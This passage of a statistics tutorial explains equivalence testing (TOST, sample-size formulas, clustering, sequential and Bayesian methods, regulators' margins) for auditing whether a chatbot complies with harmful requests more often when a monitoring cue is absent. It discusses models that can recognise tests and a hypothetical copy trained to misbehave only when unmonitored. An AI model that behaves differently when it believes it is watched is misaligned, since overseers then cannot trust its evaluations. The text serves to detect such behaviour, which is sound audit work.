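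These numbers are for a true effect of exactly zero, and even a small effect raises them. If the cue adds half a point, the auditor needs about 1,800 pairs for a margin of ±2 points and about 16,000 for ±1. Planning for an effect of zero is therefore risky when the margin is narrow.

Some claims have only one margin, such as "the cue does not raise compliance by more than two points". An acceptable model can then fail only if the measured increase is too high, so the entire 20 percent allowed chance of failing such a model falls on that side, and 0.842 replaces 1.282 in the sample-size calculation. The auditor needs only 1,005 pairs, but cannot tell from this test whether the cue lowers compliance by more than two points.

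Auditors cannot always form pairs, for example when they compare the records of different people. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) give formulas for such comparisons in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*. They recommend sampling each group in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes, so the groups may differ in size. Their formulas are for detecting unfairness, but they note that internal auditors may want to swap the hypotheses to conclude that a model is fair.

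### Evidence from compressed models

The formula requires a discordance rate, which an auditor has to estimate from a pilot or from similar audits. The largest collection of such rates comes from work on compressed language models, whose weights are stored with fewer bits. Developers say that the compressed model is as good as the original, and *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Amogh Singh, 2026) treated this as an equivalence claim. Singh compared the two versions of a model on the same prompts, whereas the audit described here compares one model on two versions of a prompt.

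Singh gathered 1,707 comparisons from public evaluation records. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of questions that switched between right and wrong was 12 percent. In 145 comparisons the accuracy did not change, yet in 128 of these the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, compression broke 34 of 198 answers and fixed 34 others. An ordinary test for a difference in accuracy gives a p-value of 1, but a 90 percent interval for the difference would run from about −6.9 to +6.9 points.

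In another comparison, two versions of the same model, compressed by different methods, answered 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracies differed by 0.58 points, but 17.66 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong from one version to the other. Singh calculates that certifying equivalence within two points at that rate of switching would take 2,730 problems.

That number is too low. Singh aims for 80 percent power but gets only 60 percent, because he uses 0.842 where a test with two margins needs 1.282. Lakens uses the correct value. The correction multiplies all of Singh's sample sizes by about 1.385, so this comparison needs about 3,780 problems. The table applies the correction to some of his results for a margin of two points.

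| Benchmark | Median discordance rate | Items according to Singh | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | about 720 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

With the corrected value, certifying equivalence takes about 9 percent more items than detecting a difference at the same margin with a two-sided significance test of the same power. This reverses a remark that detection takes more items. Lakens also says equivalence tests need slightly larger samples.

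The error does not affect Singh's observation that a benchmark's difficulty is a poor guide to sample size. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many items, because compression changes fewer of its answers. The error also does not affect his comparison with unpaired designs, which would need 2.3 to 14.7 times as many items, depending on the benchmark. However, an auditor should not reuse these discordance rates for a monitoring cue, because adding a sentence to a prompt may not change as many answers as compression does.

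When Singh applied TOST with a margin of two points to the 1,707 comparisons, only 121 passed. An ordinary significance test found a difference in 390, of which 11 also passed TOST. The other 1,207, or 71 percent, showed neither equivalence nor a difference, in many cases because the evaluation was small.

### A reporting standard

Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. He collected 17 claims from research papers, model cards and vendors' documents, and excluded one because its source did not contain the sentence he had recorded. None of the remaining 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number measured afterwards. None had published item-by-item results for the tasks it covered, although three had them for other tasks.

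Singh does not call any of these claims false. His method could not assess five of the evaluations. Of the other eleven, only one, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, had too few items for a margin of two points. Singh calls this verdict uncertain because it depends on a discordance rate that the paper does not report. The corrected formula makes the verdict firmer, because the evaluation had 1,838 items and would need about 1,890 even at the lower quartile of the rates he considers. Under the same formula, the other ten still have enough items at the median rates. Most of these developers could have met a proper standard by doing little more than stating a margin and publishing a file.

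Singh's standard has five lines, which carry over to audits of reliance almost unchanged:

1. State the margin before the evaluation.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the discordance rate beside the net difference.
4. Give the sample size next to the number required.
5. Release the result for every item.

The fourth line is most useful before the audit, since afterwards the width of the interval shows how precise the result is. The last line lets others look for subgroups the auditor did not consider.

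The standard should probably also require auditors to fix the scoring rule before seeing the results. In a small side experiment, Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from a model's output, and the reported accuracy rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. The stricter rule had rejected answers with a dollar sign in front of the number. An auditor who chose the rule afterward could easily move an effect across the equivalence margin.

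### Similar prompts and repeated runs

The standard error in the worked example assumes that the 2,000 pairs are independent. But auditors often generate many prompts from a few templates. Suppose the 2,000 requests came from 100 templates with 20 variants each. If the cue raises compliance for one variant, it may well do so for the other 19 from the same template, so each new variant adds less information than a new template would.

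With *k* variants per template and a correlation of ρ between the scores of pairs from one template, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ.

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes this factor 2.9. The standard error rises from 0.57 to 0.97 points and the 90 percent interval widens to between −1.1 and 2.1, so the chatbot no longer passes at ±2. Writing more variants would not help much, because at this correlation 100 templates can never provide more information than 1,000 independent pairs, and the test needs 1,392.

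The auditor rarely knows the correlation in advance, but does not need it for an analysis that treats each template as one unit of evidence. One option is to average the scores within each template and run TOST on the 100 averages. Another is the *bootstrap*, in which the auditor repeatedly draws whole templates at random with replacement and recalculates the difference each time.

Repeated runs of the same prompt need similar care. If the auditor runs both versions of 200 requests ten times each, the result is not 2,000 independent pairs. The correct procedure is to calculate, for each request, the difference between the two compliance rates, and to run the test on these 200 differences. With *K* runs of each version, the variance of the mean difference is

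[variance of the true effect between requests + (variance from the model's randomness) / *K*] / *n*.

Repeating a request reduces only the error caused by randomness in the model's outputs. If all of the 6.5 percent discordance came from that randomness, the auditor could replace 1,392 requests run once with about 280 run five times, for about the same number of runs. If it came from effects that differ between requests, the repeats would not help. When the number of runs is limited, new requests are at least as good as repeats for estimating the average effect. Repeats are useful when good requests are scarce or when the auditor wants to estimate the effect on particular requests.

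The same reasoning applies to claims about a training method, where each trained model is a single unit of evidence. Singh compared two compression methods that each adjust the model using a random sample of text. He repeated the comparison with five samples for each of four models on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the sample. On MMLU, the variation in accuracy between samples was 1.6 to 5.9 times the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Testing one compressed model on more questions cannot reduce that variation. A developer who wants to claim that a training method removes reliance on a cue would have to train several models with it and test each one.

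### Several cues or groups

An audit usually covers more than one input. Suppose the developer claims that none of ten monitoring cues changes compliance by two points or more. The chatbot must then pass the tests for all ten cues. As with the two halves of TOST, no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary, because if any cue does have an effect that large, the chatbot can pass only if the test for that cue wrongly finds equivalence.

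Requiring a chatbot to pass all ten tests reduces statistical power. If each test has an 80 percent chance of passing an acceptable chatbot and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all ten is only 11 percent. To raise that chance to 80 percent, the auditor needs about 2,500 pairs per cue instead of 1,392. A developer may find this harsh, but a claim about all ten cues requires passing all ten tests.

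The developer needs to correct for multiple tests if it wants credit for each cue that passes. With ten cues that all have effects right at the margin, the chance that at least one passes by mistake can reach 40 percent. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent error rate by ten, which means using 99 percent intervals. The chatbot in the worked example would still pass narrowly, with an upper limit of 1.97 points.

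*Equivalence Tests*, a guide to the marginaleffects statistics package, compares how engine power relates to fuel economy in cars with three, four and five gears. Only one of the three pairwise differences is shown to fall within the stated margin, so the results don't support a claim that all three groups are alike. A claim about that one pair would still hold after correcting for three tests, because its p-value is far below 0.001.

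*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) tested a claim of the first kind on five variants of a small language model, which differ in how they route words to specialized parts of the network. Each variant was trained three times. All ten pairwise comparisons passed TOST with a margin of 0.03 on the model's prediction loss, although six showed small but detectable differences. A sixth design with a standard router fell outside the margin, so the test did not pass every design. However, the bootstrap resampled batches of test text, so the p-values do not capture the variation between training runs, which the paper reports separately.

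### Looking at the data more than once

The 5 percent limit holds only if the auditor decides when to stop before seeing the results. If the auditor tests 1,000 pairs and, if the chatbot does not pass, adds another 1,000 and tests again, a chatbot whose effect is exactly at the margin has about an 8 percent chance of passing one of the two tests. Further tests raise that figure. Adding pairs this way is tempting because collecting more data is the sensible response to an undecided result.

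An auditor who plans to analyze the results twice can split the 5 percent error rate evenly between the two analyses and use 95 percent intervals in each. The auditor can also fairly safely check the discordance rate partway through and adjust the sample size, as long as they see only how many pairs are discordant and not in which direction.

An auditor who wants to check the results after each pair needs a different method. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) imagine a skeptic who starts with one unit of money and bets on each new result that the model is unfair. The bets are set so that, if the model is fair, the skeptic cannot expect to make money and has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The auditor can therefore check continuously and declare the model unfair when the skeptic reaches 20.

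Their null hypothesis is that the model is fair, so a skeptic who stays poor proves nothing. For an equivalence claim, the auditor can turn the method around and use two bettors, one betting that the effect is below +*m* and the other that it is above −*m*. After a pair with score *d*, which is +1, 0 or −1, their money is multiplied by

1 + λ(*m* − *d*) and 1 + λ(*m* + *d*),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the result. The chatbot passes once both bettors have reached 20 units. With λ = 0.3 and a margin of two points, the bettor against −2 has about 8,000 units at the end of the 2,000 pairs in the worked example, but the bettor against +2 has only about 17. Unless that bettor had reached 20 earlier, the auditor would have to continue, although the ordinary TOST passes the same data comfortably.

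The test loses this sensitivity because it lets the auditor stop at any time. A fixed sample is better for a single certification with a known budget. Betting is better when results arrive continuously, or when the parties cannot agree in advance on how long the audit should last.

### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that this particular chatbot is acceptable, whereas TOST only limits how often an auditor passes unacceptable models. The auditor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true effect before the audit, and updates it with the data to obtain a *posterior*. In this analysis, the range between −*m* and +*m* is called the *region of practical equivalence*. Under one rule, the auditor passes the model if the posterior probability of this region exceeds 95 percent. Under another, the auditor passes it if a 95 percent posterior interval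 lies entirely inside the region.

If the prior treats all effects as equally plausible, the results resemble those of TOST. The posterior probability that the effect is within two points is 99.6 percent with the 2,000 pairs and 71 percent with the 200. With the 2,000 pairs and a margin of one point, it is 81 percent. Each probability equals one minus the sum of the two one-sided p-values, so the 95 percent rule is slightly stricter than TOST, which requires only that each p-value be below 5 percent.

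A different prior can change the verdict. Suppose the developer argues that monitoring cues rarely matter and proposes a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of one point. The audit with 200 pairs then gives a 98 percent probability, and the chatbot passes. But the prior alone put the probability at 95 percent, so the developer has assumed most of what the audit was supposed to show. When the two sides have opposing interests, an auditor should either use a prior that both sides accept or show that the verdict holds under a skeptical one.

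A Bayesian analysis is more attractive when there is relevant earlier evidence, such as audits of previous versions of the same model. An auditor can also interpret the posterior without a fixed stopping point. But with a flat prior, an auditor who keeps sampling until the posterior probability of equivalence exceeds 95 percent will still pass a model whose true effect is at the equivalence margin more often than an auditor who looks once. Lakens prefers equivalence tests partly because researchers can adopt them without changing their whole approach to statistics.

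In *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, the statistician Dennis Lindley (1998) argued against starting with the choice of threshold. He argued that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision, which should depend on the losses from each possible mistake, and that the result can differ seriously from that of a significance test. Suppose that wrongly passing the chatbot would do 100 times as much harm as wrongly withholding a pass. The auditor should then pass it only if the probability that it is acceptable exceeds about 99 percent. With a flat prior, the 2,000 pairs are enough to meet that threshold. If wrongly passing it would do 1,000 times as much harm as withholding a pass, the threshold would be about 99.9 percent, and the auditor would need more pairs.

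## How drug and environmental regulators test claims of no difference

Drug regulators have used TOST since at least the early 1990s, and environmental regulators apply similar reasoning to waste water and former nuclear sites. In most of these cases, the regulator presumes that the product or site is unacceptable until the applicant shows otherwise. The arithmetic is close to that of the chatbot audit, so auditors of models can learn more from how regulators chose their margins and what else they require before they trust a result.

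### Generic drugs

A company that wants to sell a generic drug can usually show *bioequivalence* instead of repeating the original trials on patients. This means that its tablet delivers about as much of the drug into the blood as the original does, at about the same speed. In a typical study, each volunteer takes both products on separate occasions, in random order. Researchers then compare the two products' peak concentration in the blood and total exposure, which is the area under the curve of concentration against time.

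The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common guidelines, set out the current test in *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), also known as M13A. The null hypothesis is that the products are not bioequivalent. To reject it, the company must show that the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original lies within 80.00 to 125.00 percent for both measures. These limits are symmetric on the logarithmic scale used in the analysis, because 125 percent is the inverse of 80 percent, so the result is the same whichever product is in the denominator.

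The margin is given to two decimal places, but the reason for it is less exact. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2022 draft of *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* attributes the margin to a clinical judgment that products outside it should not reach the market.

The whole interval has to fit inside the range, so the estimate must be much closer to 100 percent than the limits are. If exposure in the same person varies by about 20 percent from one dose to the next, a study of 24 volunteers can pass only with an estimated ratio between about 88 and 113 percent. People sometimes misread the rule as allowing a generic to be 20 percent weaker than the original.

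Some drugs vary much more than that. At 30 percent variation, a study of 12 volunteers, the smallest number that ICH accepts, could pass only if the estimated ratio were within 0.6 points of 100 percent. For these *highly variable* drugs, FDA's draft ties the margin to the variability of the original product. If σ is the standard deviation of log exposure when the same person takes the original repeatedly, the difference in mean log exposure must be smaller than

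(ln 1.25 / 0.25) × σ ≈ 0.89σ.

This rule applies when σ is at least 0.294, or about 30 percent variation. At σ = 0.5, the limits widen to 64 and 156 percent, but the estimated ratio must still lie between 80 and 125 percent.

Generics of drugs with a *narrow therapeutic index*, for which a small change in dose can cause serious harm, must pass both the ordinary test and a scaled one. With the constants FDA has used for these drugs, the scaled limits are about 90 to 111 percent when exposure to the original varies by 10 percent. The company must also show that exposure to the generic does not vary much more than exposure to the original.

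FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026) is the final version of this guidance and replaced a 2001 text. In the accompanying notice, FDA (2026) said the guidance now gives more detail on the rules for both kinds of drug. ICH has left those rules to a later guideline.

A margin that widens with variability would be risky in an audit of a model, because the developer could get a wider margin by making its model less consistent. A generic drug manufacturer cannot do this, because its margin depends on the variability of the original drug, which it does not control.

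ICH also wants the study to be likely to detect any difference between the products. It recommends healthy volunteers because their results vary less for reasons unrelated to the products. It usually recommends a single dose on an empty stomach because that tends to distinguish two formulations best. If the original's label allows a tablet that dissolves on the tongue to be taken with or without water, the volunteers take it without water because a difference is more likely to show that way. For complex formulations that food may affect differently, the company has to run the comparison both with and without a meal.

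Other rules limit the company's choice of evidence. It must specify the statistical model in advance and document exclusions before anyone analyses the blood samples. It cannot exclude a volunteer merely because their result is extreme. It must also list every relevant study it ran, whatever the outcome. Otherwise, it could keep repeating the study of a doubtful product and submit only the one that passed.

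### Trials without a placebo

A new drug for a deadly disease often has to compete with one that already works. Giving some patients a placebo would then be unethical, so the company compares the new drug with the existing one and tries to show that it is not worse by more than a margin *M*. This is a *non-inferiority trial*. If *C* is the benefit of the existing drug and *T* that of the new one, the hypotheses are

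H₀: *C* − *T* ≥ *M* against H₁: *C* − *T* < *M*.

Only one direction matters, because nobody objects to a better drug.

The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) distinguishes two margins. *M1* is the entire benefit that the existing drug presumably has over a placebo, so a new drug that is worse than the existing one by less than M1 must still have some benefit. *M2* is the largest loss of benefit that would be clinically acceptable, and it cannot exceed M1.

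FDA illustrates both with reteplase, a heart attack drug tested against streptokinase, the clot-dissolving drug in Altman and Bland's example. The pooled placebo-controlled trials of streptokinase showed that it reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1 points. To be cautious, FDA used the lower limit as M1. It then decided that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The trial ruled out mortality that much higher with reteplase than with streptokinase, and FDA approved the drug.

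The choice of M1 depends on the *constancy assumption*, that the existing drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. Researchers cannot check this directly without a placebo group. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to the treatments of the time. Patients now also take other effective drugs, and the old trials did not measure how much an ACE inhibitor adds to those drugs.

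If the existing drug has no effect in the new trial, a useless new drug will look just as good. Since 1985, under the US regulation 21 CFR 314.126, the report of a trial meant to show similarity should assess whether the trial could have detected a difference, because similarity can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective". Regulators call this ability *assay sensitivity*. In a non-inferiority trial, it means that the existing drug would have beaten a placebo by at least M1 if the trial had included a placebo group.

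To argue that a new trial has assay sensitivity, researchers need earlier trials that reliably detected the existing drug's effect, a new trial that resembles them, and careful conduct of the new trial. For many conditions, earlier trials have not detected the effect reliably. FDA notes that even well-run trials often fail to distinguish effective drugs for depression, anxiety or pain from a placebo, so a non-inferiority trial of such a drug may be uninformative.

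Careless work is also more dangerous in a trial meant to show no difference than in an ordinary trial, because it can hide a real difference. Suppose the new drug causes 1.5 more deaths per 100 patients than the old one, but a third of the patients in both groups never take their medicine. The difference shrinks to about one death per 100, which is inside reteplase's margin. In a trial meant to show that the new drug is better, the same carelessness would hurt the company by hiding the drug's benefit. Similarly, an auditor who uses a cue that only weakly signals the forbidden input, or a scoring rule that often misclassifies the answers, makes the model look more neutral than it is.

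FDA's usual method includes some protection against a failure of constancy. It takes the pessimistic end of a 95 percent interval twice, once for the old trials and once for the new one. This amounts to giving the new drug's estimated benefit over placebo a standard error of

SE(old) + SE(new),

whereas the usual formula for combining independent estimates gives

√[SE(old)² + SE(new)²],

which is always smaller. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) considers that this extra caution may not be enough. Its size depends on the precision of the new trial, which nobody knows at the planning stage. EMA therefore usually expects companies to preserve a substantial part of the existing drug's effect as well.

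EMA set out this view in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which was open for comment until 31 May 2026. The draft does not cover bioequivalence. It uses 95 percent intervals, which leave out 2.5 percent at each end instead of 5. In the chatbot audit, this stricter standard would raise the number of pairs needed for a two-point margin from 1,392 to about 1,708.

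EMA also wants the protocol to specify in advance how the company will assess assay sensitivity. With a placebo group, the company can check that the existing drug beats the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials. Without one, it has to compare the trial with earlier ones, including the patients' characteristics, departures from the protocol and missing data. If assay sensitivity is questionable, the comparison may be impossible to interpret, even with a narrow confidence interval.

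For equivalence tests, EMA asks for an outcome measure that is sensitive to differences, even if another measure would matter more to patients. It also advises against reducing a continuous measure to "responded" or "did not respond". This advice applies to models too, because an input can change a model's log-odds without changing its final answers.

### Heart-rhythm studies

Some drugs delay the heart's electrical recovery between beats. This lengthens the *QT interval* on an electrocardiogram and can lead to a dangerous arrhythmia called torsade de pointes. The arrhythmia is too rare for a company to rule out in a small trial, so regulators ask companies to study the QT interval, corrected for heart rate, instead. ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), known as E14, sets out the standard design for these studies.

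Volunteers take the new drug or a placebo, and researchers compare the average QT intervals at several times after the dose. The null hypothesis is that the drug lengthens the QT interval by at least 10 milliseconds (ms) at one or more of these times. The study counts as negative, which is the reassuring result, if the upper limit of the one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for the largest difference is below 10 ms.

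Earlier drugs that lengthened the interval by about 5 ms or less do not appear to cause the arrhythmia, so ICH chose the 10 ms limit to give reasonable assurance that the true effect is no more than about 5 ms. However, the test rules out only effects of 10 ms or more. A very precise study with an estimate of 8 ms and a standard error of 1 ms would have an upper limit of 9.6 ms and would still be negative.

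These studies also include a *positive control*, a drug already known to lengthen the interval, so that researchers can check each study's assay sensitivity. In its questions and answers on the guideline, ICH (2022) requires that the control's effect be significantly above zero and that the study be able to detect an effect of about 5 ms. A company can meet the second requirement with a control whose lower confidence limit exceeds 5 ms, or with one whose estimated effect is close to 5 ms. The control's effect should also resemble the drug's usual effect.

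Suppose the upper limit for a new drug is 7 ms. If the control lengthens the interval by an estimated 8 ms, with a lower limit of 6 ms, and this is its usual effect, the study is negative. If the control's estimated effect is only 2 ms, with a lower limit of −1 ms, the same upper limit for the new drug is not good evidence that it is safe, because the study also missed an effect known to exist. A control with a very large effect is not much help, because a study that can detect a 30 ms effect could still miss a 5 ms one. In that case ICH suggests looking at times when the control's effect is weaker.

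A company can leave out the positive control if it has tested the drug at high enough concentrations, commonly twice the highest that patients are likely to reach. It can sometimes rely on laboratory and animal evidence instead. Without a control or this other evidence, regulators are reluctant to conclude that the drug has no effect. But a study with unproven sensitivity can still support a weaker claim, because an upper limit below 10 ms makes an average effect as large as 20 ms unlikely.

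### Diabetes drugs and the heart

In 2007 a meta-analysis suggested that rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug sold as Avandia, might increase the risk of heart attacks. FDA responded with *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), guidance that set two limits on the cardiovascular risk of new diabetes drugs. Before applying for approval, a company had to show that the upper end of a 95 percent interval for the risk ratio, the risk with the new drug divided by the risk in the comparison group, was below 1.8. If the upper end was still 1.3 or more, the company generally had to run another trial after approval. FDA thus presumed first that the drug raised the risk by at least 80 percent, and later that it raised the risk by at least 30 percent, until the company's data showed otherwise.

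The two limits differ greatly in how much evidence they require. With equal groups and uncommon events, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is about 2/√*d*, where *d* is the total number of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. For a drug that does not change the risk, a 90 percent chance of meeting a limit *L* requires

*d* = [2 × (1.96 + 1.282) / ln *L*]².

A limit of 1.8 requires about 122 events, and a limit of 1.3 requires about 611. The looser limit let patients have a new drug years earlier. It did not mean that FDA would accept an 80 percent increase in heart attacks, since with 122 events a drug could pass only if its estimated risk ratio was below about 1.26. An auditor could similarly approve a model provisionally at a wide margin and require a narrower one once the developer has collected more data.

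FDA later reconsidered the policy. In October 2018 its advisory committee discussed the completed trials, and FDA asked the committee about the value of each limit, among other questions. FDA proposed a replacement in March 2020. By then, none of the trials had found the increase in risk that prompted the guidance, according to Mezher (2020) in *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported in *Type 2 Diabetes Drugs Can Skip Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* that FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and turned its attention to longer trials with a wider range of patients and safety problems.

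It made sense to presume harm after the rosiglitazone scare, and less sense after a run of reassuring trials, so the withdrawal does not show that the limits were a mistake. But a limit on one kind of harm can miss another. The trial of saxagliptin, for example, found no increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined, though more patients on the drug were hospitalized for heart failure.

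### Waste water and nuclear sites

Factories and sewage plants in the United States often have to test whether their waste water harms aquatic life. A laboratory keeps small organisms, such as water fleas, in diluted waste water and in clean control water, then compares their survival, growth or reproduction. The traditional null hypothesis is that the waste water is not toxic, so a discharger is more likely to pass with a weak test, which can miss real harm.

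In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the Test of Significant Toxicity as an alternative. It presumes that the waste water is toxic:

H₀: mean in waste water ≤ *b* × mean in control water.

EPA set *b* at 0.75 for chronic tests, which measure lasting effects such as reduced reproduction, and at 0.80 for acute tests, which measure survival over a short period. In a chronic test, a discharger must therefore show that its wastewater reduces the measured outcome by less than 25 percent.

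For example, suppose ten water fleas in control water have 30 young each on average and ten in waste water have 21, with a standard deviation of 12 in both groups. This is a 30 percent reduction, but the results are so scattered that a conventional one-sided test gives a p-value just above 0.05, and the waste water passes. It fails EPA's test because the average of 21 is below the required 22.5.

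The margins are policy decisions about how much harm is unacceptable, and EPA also decided how often each mistake could occur. It wanted waste water with an effect at the margin to fail at least 75 percent of the time, and waste water with an effect of 10 percent or less to fail at most 5 percent of the time. The chance of wrongly passing waste water at the margin can be as high as 25 percent, depending on the species and the outcome, which is five times what drug regulators allow for generics. EPA accepted this higher error rate to protect dischargers whose water is clean.

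Owners of former nuclear sites must pass a similar test before releasing the land for other uses. Four US agencies wrote the Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM) for these surveys. In the manual's Scenario A, the surveyor presumes that contamination exceeds the release limit, and the owner needs enough measurements to reject that presumption. In Scenario B, the surveyor presumes that the site meets the limit.

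Scenario B is useful when the limit is close to the natural background, which varies from place to place, because even an uncontaminated site might then fail under Scenario A. But a weak survey favours the owner under Scenario B, so the surveyor has to show that the survey had enough power to detect contamination that matters. Schuirmann's criticism of adding a power requirement to a significance test applies here too.

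The margin in these surveys is derived from a limit on the radiation dose that a future occupant could receive. For sites that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission releases without restrictions, the limit is 25 millirem a year. Specialists convert this dose into a concentration that surveyors can measure, using models of how people would be exposed through, for example, soil, food and water. Besides checking the average concentration, surveyors scan for small areas of high contamination, which have separate limits, because a low average could hide a dangerous spot.

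### What these rules take for granted

All of these tests require a defined population to which the result applies. ICH accepts healthy volunteers as stand-ins for patients in most bioequivalence studies because a difference between two tablets should show up in both groups. A surveyor can draw a boundary around a site and sample within it. A general-purpose chatbot's inputs have no such boundary, since users can type anything and their requests change over time. It is more reasonable to assume a defined population for a model with a narrow job, such as ranking applications for one kind of post.

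The product must also stay the same after the test. ICH usually requires the tested tablets to come from a batch of at least 100,000 units or a tenth of production scale, whichever is larger. Companies use further bioequivalence studies to support later manufacturing changes. Every copy of a neural network with fixed weights is identical, so in this respect it is more stable than a tablet. But providers update models, instructions and connected tools, and there is usually no settled rule for when an update requires a new test.

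Regulators can mostly assume that testing something does not change how it behaves. This holds for a drug's effect on the heart's QT interval and for the level of contamination in soil. Human volunteers are a partial exception because they may forget or avoid a tablet, so ICH recommends checking their mouths after each dose. The assumption is also less safe for manufactured products. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that many of its diesel cars contained software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. For language models the assumption is seriously doubtful, because some can recognize when they are being tested.

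Most of the tests also summarize the effect as an average, in which opposite effects on different patients could cancel out. In 2001 FDA introduced a test of *individual bioequivalence*, which accounted for how much the difference between the products varied from patient to patient, but according to its 2022 draft, FDA no longer uses this test for regulation. Estimating that variation reliably requires a study in which volunteers take each product more than once. It may be reasonable to expect opposite effects to be rare for drugs, but the same expectation needs much more support for neural networks.

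Finally, regulators use knowledge from outside the study to justify the margin. For the QT interval, they had a record of which drugs had caused arrhythmias, and for reteplase, they had placebo-controlled trials of streptokinase. The 80 to 125 percent range rests on judgment, but it concerns exposure to drugs that doctors already know how to use. There is no comparable record of the harm done when a monitoring cue changes a chatbot's compliance rate by one or five points. An auditor can use the same kinds of tests but needs another way to justify the margin.

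## Choosing the margin

The choice of margin can determine whether models count as equivalent. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared five model variants, and all ten pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.03, but only five pairs were at 0.02. At 0.05, the standard-router design, which they present as really different, would have counted as equivalent to the best of the five, because the 90 percent interval for the difference ran from 0.025 to 0.041.

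A developer usually prefers a wide margin, partly because the audit then needs fewer items and costs less. Singh points out that the number of items needed grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin. A sceptic will therefore want to know where the margin came from and whether the developer could have influenced it.

### Counting the altered outcomes

The most direct way to justify a margin is to work out what an effect of that size would do. Suppose the example chatbot receives a million harmful requests a year from users whom nobody is monitoring. If it complies two percentage points more often without the monitoring cue than with it, it gives 20,000 harmful answers that tests containing the cue would not have predicted. People can argue about whether 20,000 is acceptable more easily than about "two points". If the developer and the auditor decide that they could accept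 at most 5,000, the margin is

*m* = 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.5 points.

*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) recommends the same approach for experiments in which language models replace human participants. Researchers should base the margin on the intended use and fix it in advance, in the units of the outcome.

A margin set this way should convince a sceptic who accepts the tolerated number and the forecast of how many people will use the model. But if the forecast is ten million requests, tolerating 5,000 altered decisions gives a margin of 0.05 percentage points, and at the discordance rate of 6.5 percent the auditor would need more than two million pairs. A small employer that receives 500 applications a year and tolerates ten altered decisions would have a much wider margin of two points, although its applicants have as much claim to equal treatment as those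 of a large employer. Where the concern is fairness to each person, the margin probably should not be based on the total count.

The count is also a net figure, so it misses changes in opposite directions that cancel out.

### Comparing with a model known to misbehave

An auditor can instead borrow the reasoning behind M1 and M2 in drug trials, replacing the old drug's benefit with the cue's effect in a misbehaving model. Suppose researchers train a copy of the chatbot to comply with harmful requests unless the prompt contains the monitoring cue. In 500 pairs, the copy complies only when the cue is absent in 170 and only when it is present in 20. The effect is 30 points, with a 95 percent interval from 25.3 to 34.7. If the auditor takes the lower end of the interval as M1 and half of it as M2, the margin is 12.6 points.

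The table applies these margins to the 2,000 pairs from the earlier example, whose 90 percent interval runs from −0.44 to 1.44 points.

| Basis for the margin | Margin (points) | Harmful answers per million requests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5,000 extra harmful answers | 0.5 | 5,000 | Undecided |
| At most 20,000 extra harmful answers | 2 | 20,000 | Pass |
| Half the effect in the misbehaving copy | 12.6 | 126,000 | Pass |

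The two methods' margins differ by a factor of 25 between the first row and the last. Keeping half the benefit of a heart attack drug still saves lives, but misbehaving half as much as a model trained to misbehave doesn't make a model acceptable. The auditor could use a tenth instead of a half, which gives a margin of 2.5 points, but the comparison gives no reason to choose a tenth. The developer could also widen the margin by training a copy that misbehaves more.

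The opposite disagreement is also possible. Suppose the small employer withdrew its previous hiring model because the model favoured white-sounding names by 1.5 points. A new model with the same bias would be acceptable under the two-point margin from counting outcomes.

The comparison is therefore more useful as an upper limit on the margin than as a way to choose it. FDA does not let M2 exceed M1. An auditor could similarly set the margin based on the consequences, then check that it is smaller than the weakest effect people have already judged unacceptable. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* contains a related check. If real people respond to an intervention by less than the margin, a simulation that never responds to anything can pass as equivalent to them.

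*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when extended reasoning fails, leaves no room between its margin and the ceiling. The margin is five points, which is also the threshold for the effect it was meant to exclude, and the paper concedes that a pass is compatible with an effect at that level. Strictly, a pass rules out an effect of five points but not one of 4.9, which is nearly as large.

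Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, also based a margin on a gap between good and bad models. They asked 47 people to rate ten chatbots' answers to 62 questions against expert answers. Two chatbots deviated from the experts by 47 to 49 percent and the other eight by 78 to 81 percent. To show that the eight were equivalent, the researchers used a margin of five points, justifying it by the gap of 30 to 48 points between the two groups across subject areas. All 28 pairs of these chatbots passed at ±5 points, and 24 passed at ±3.

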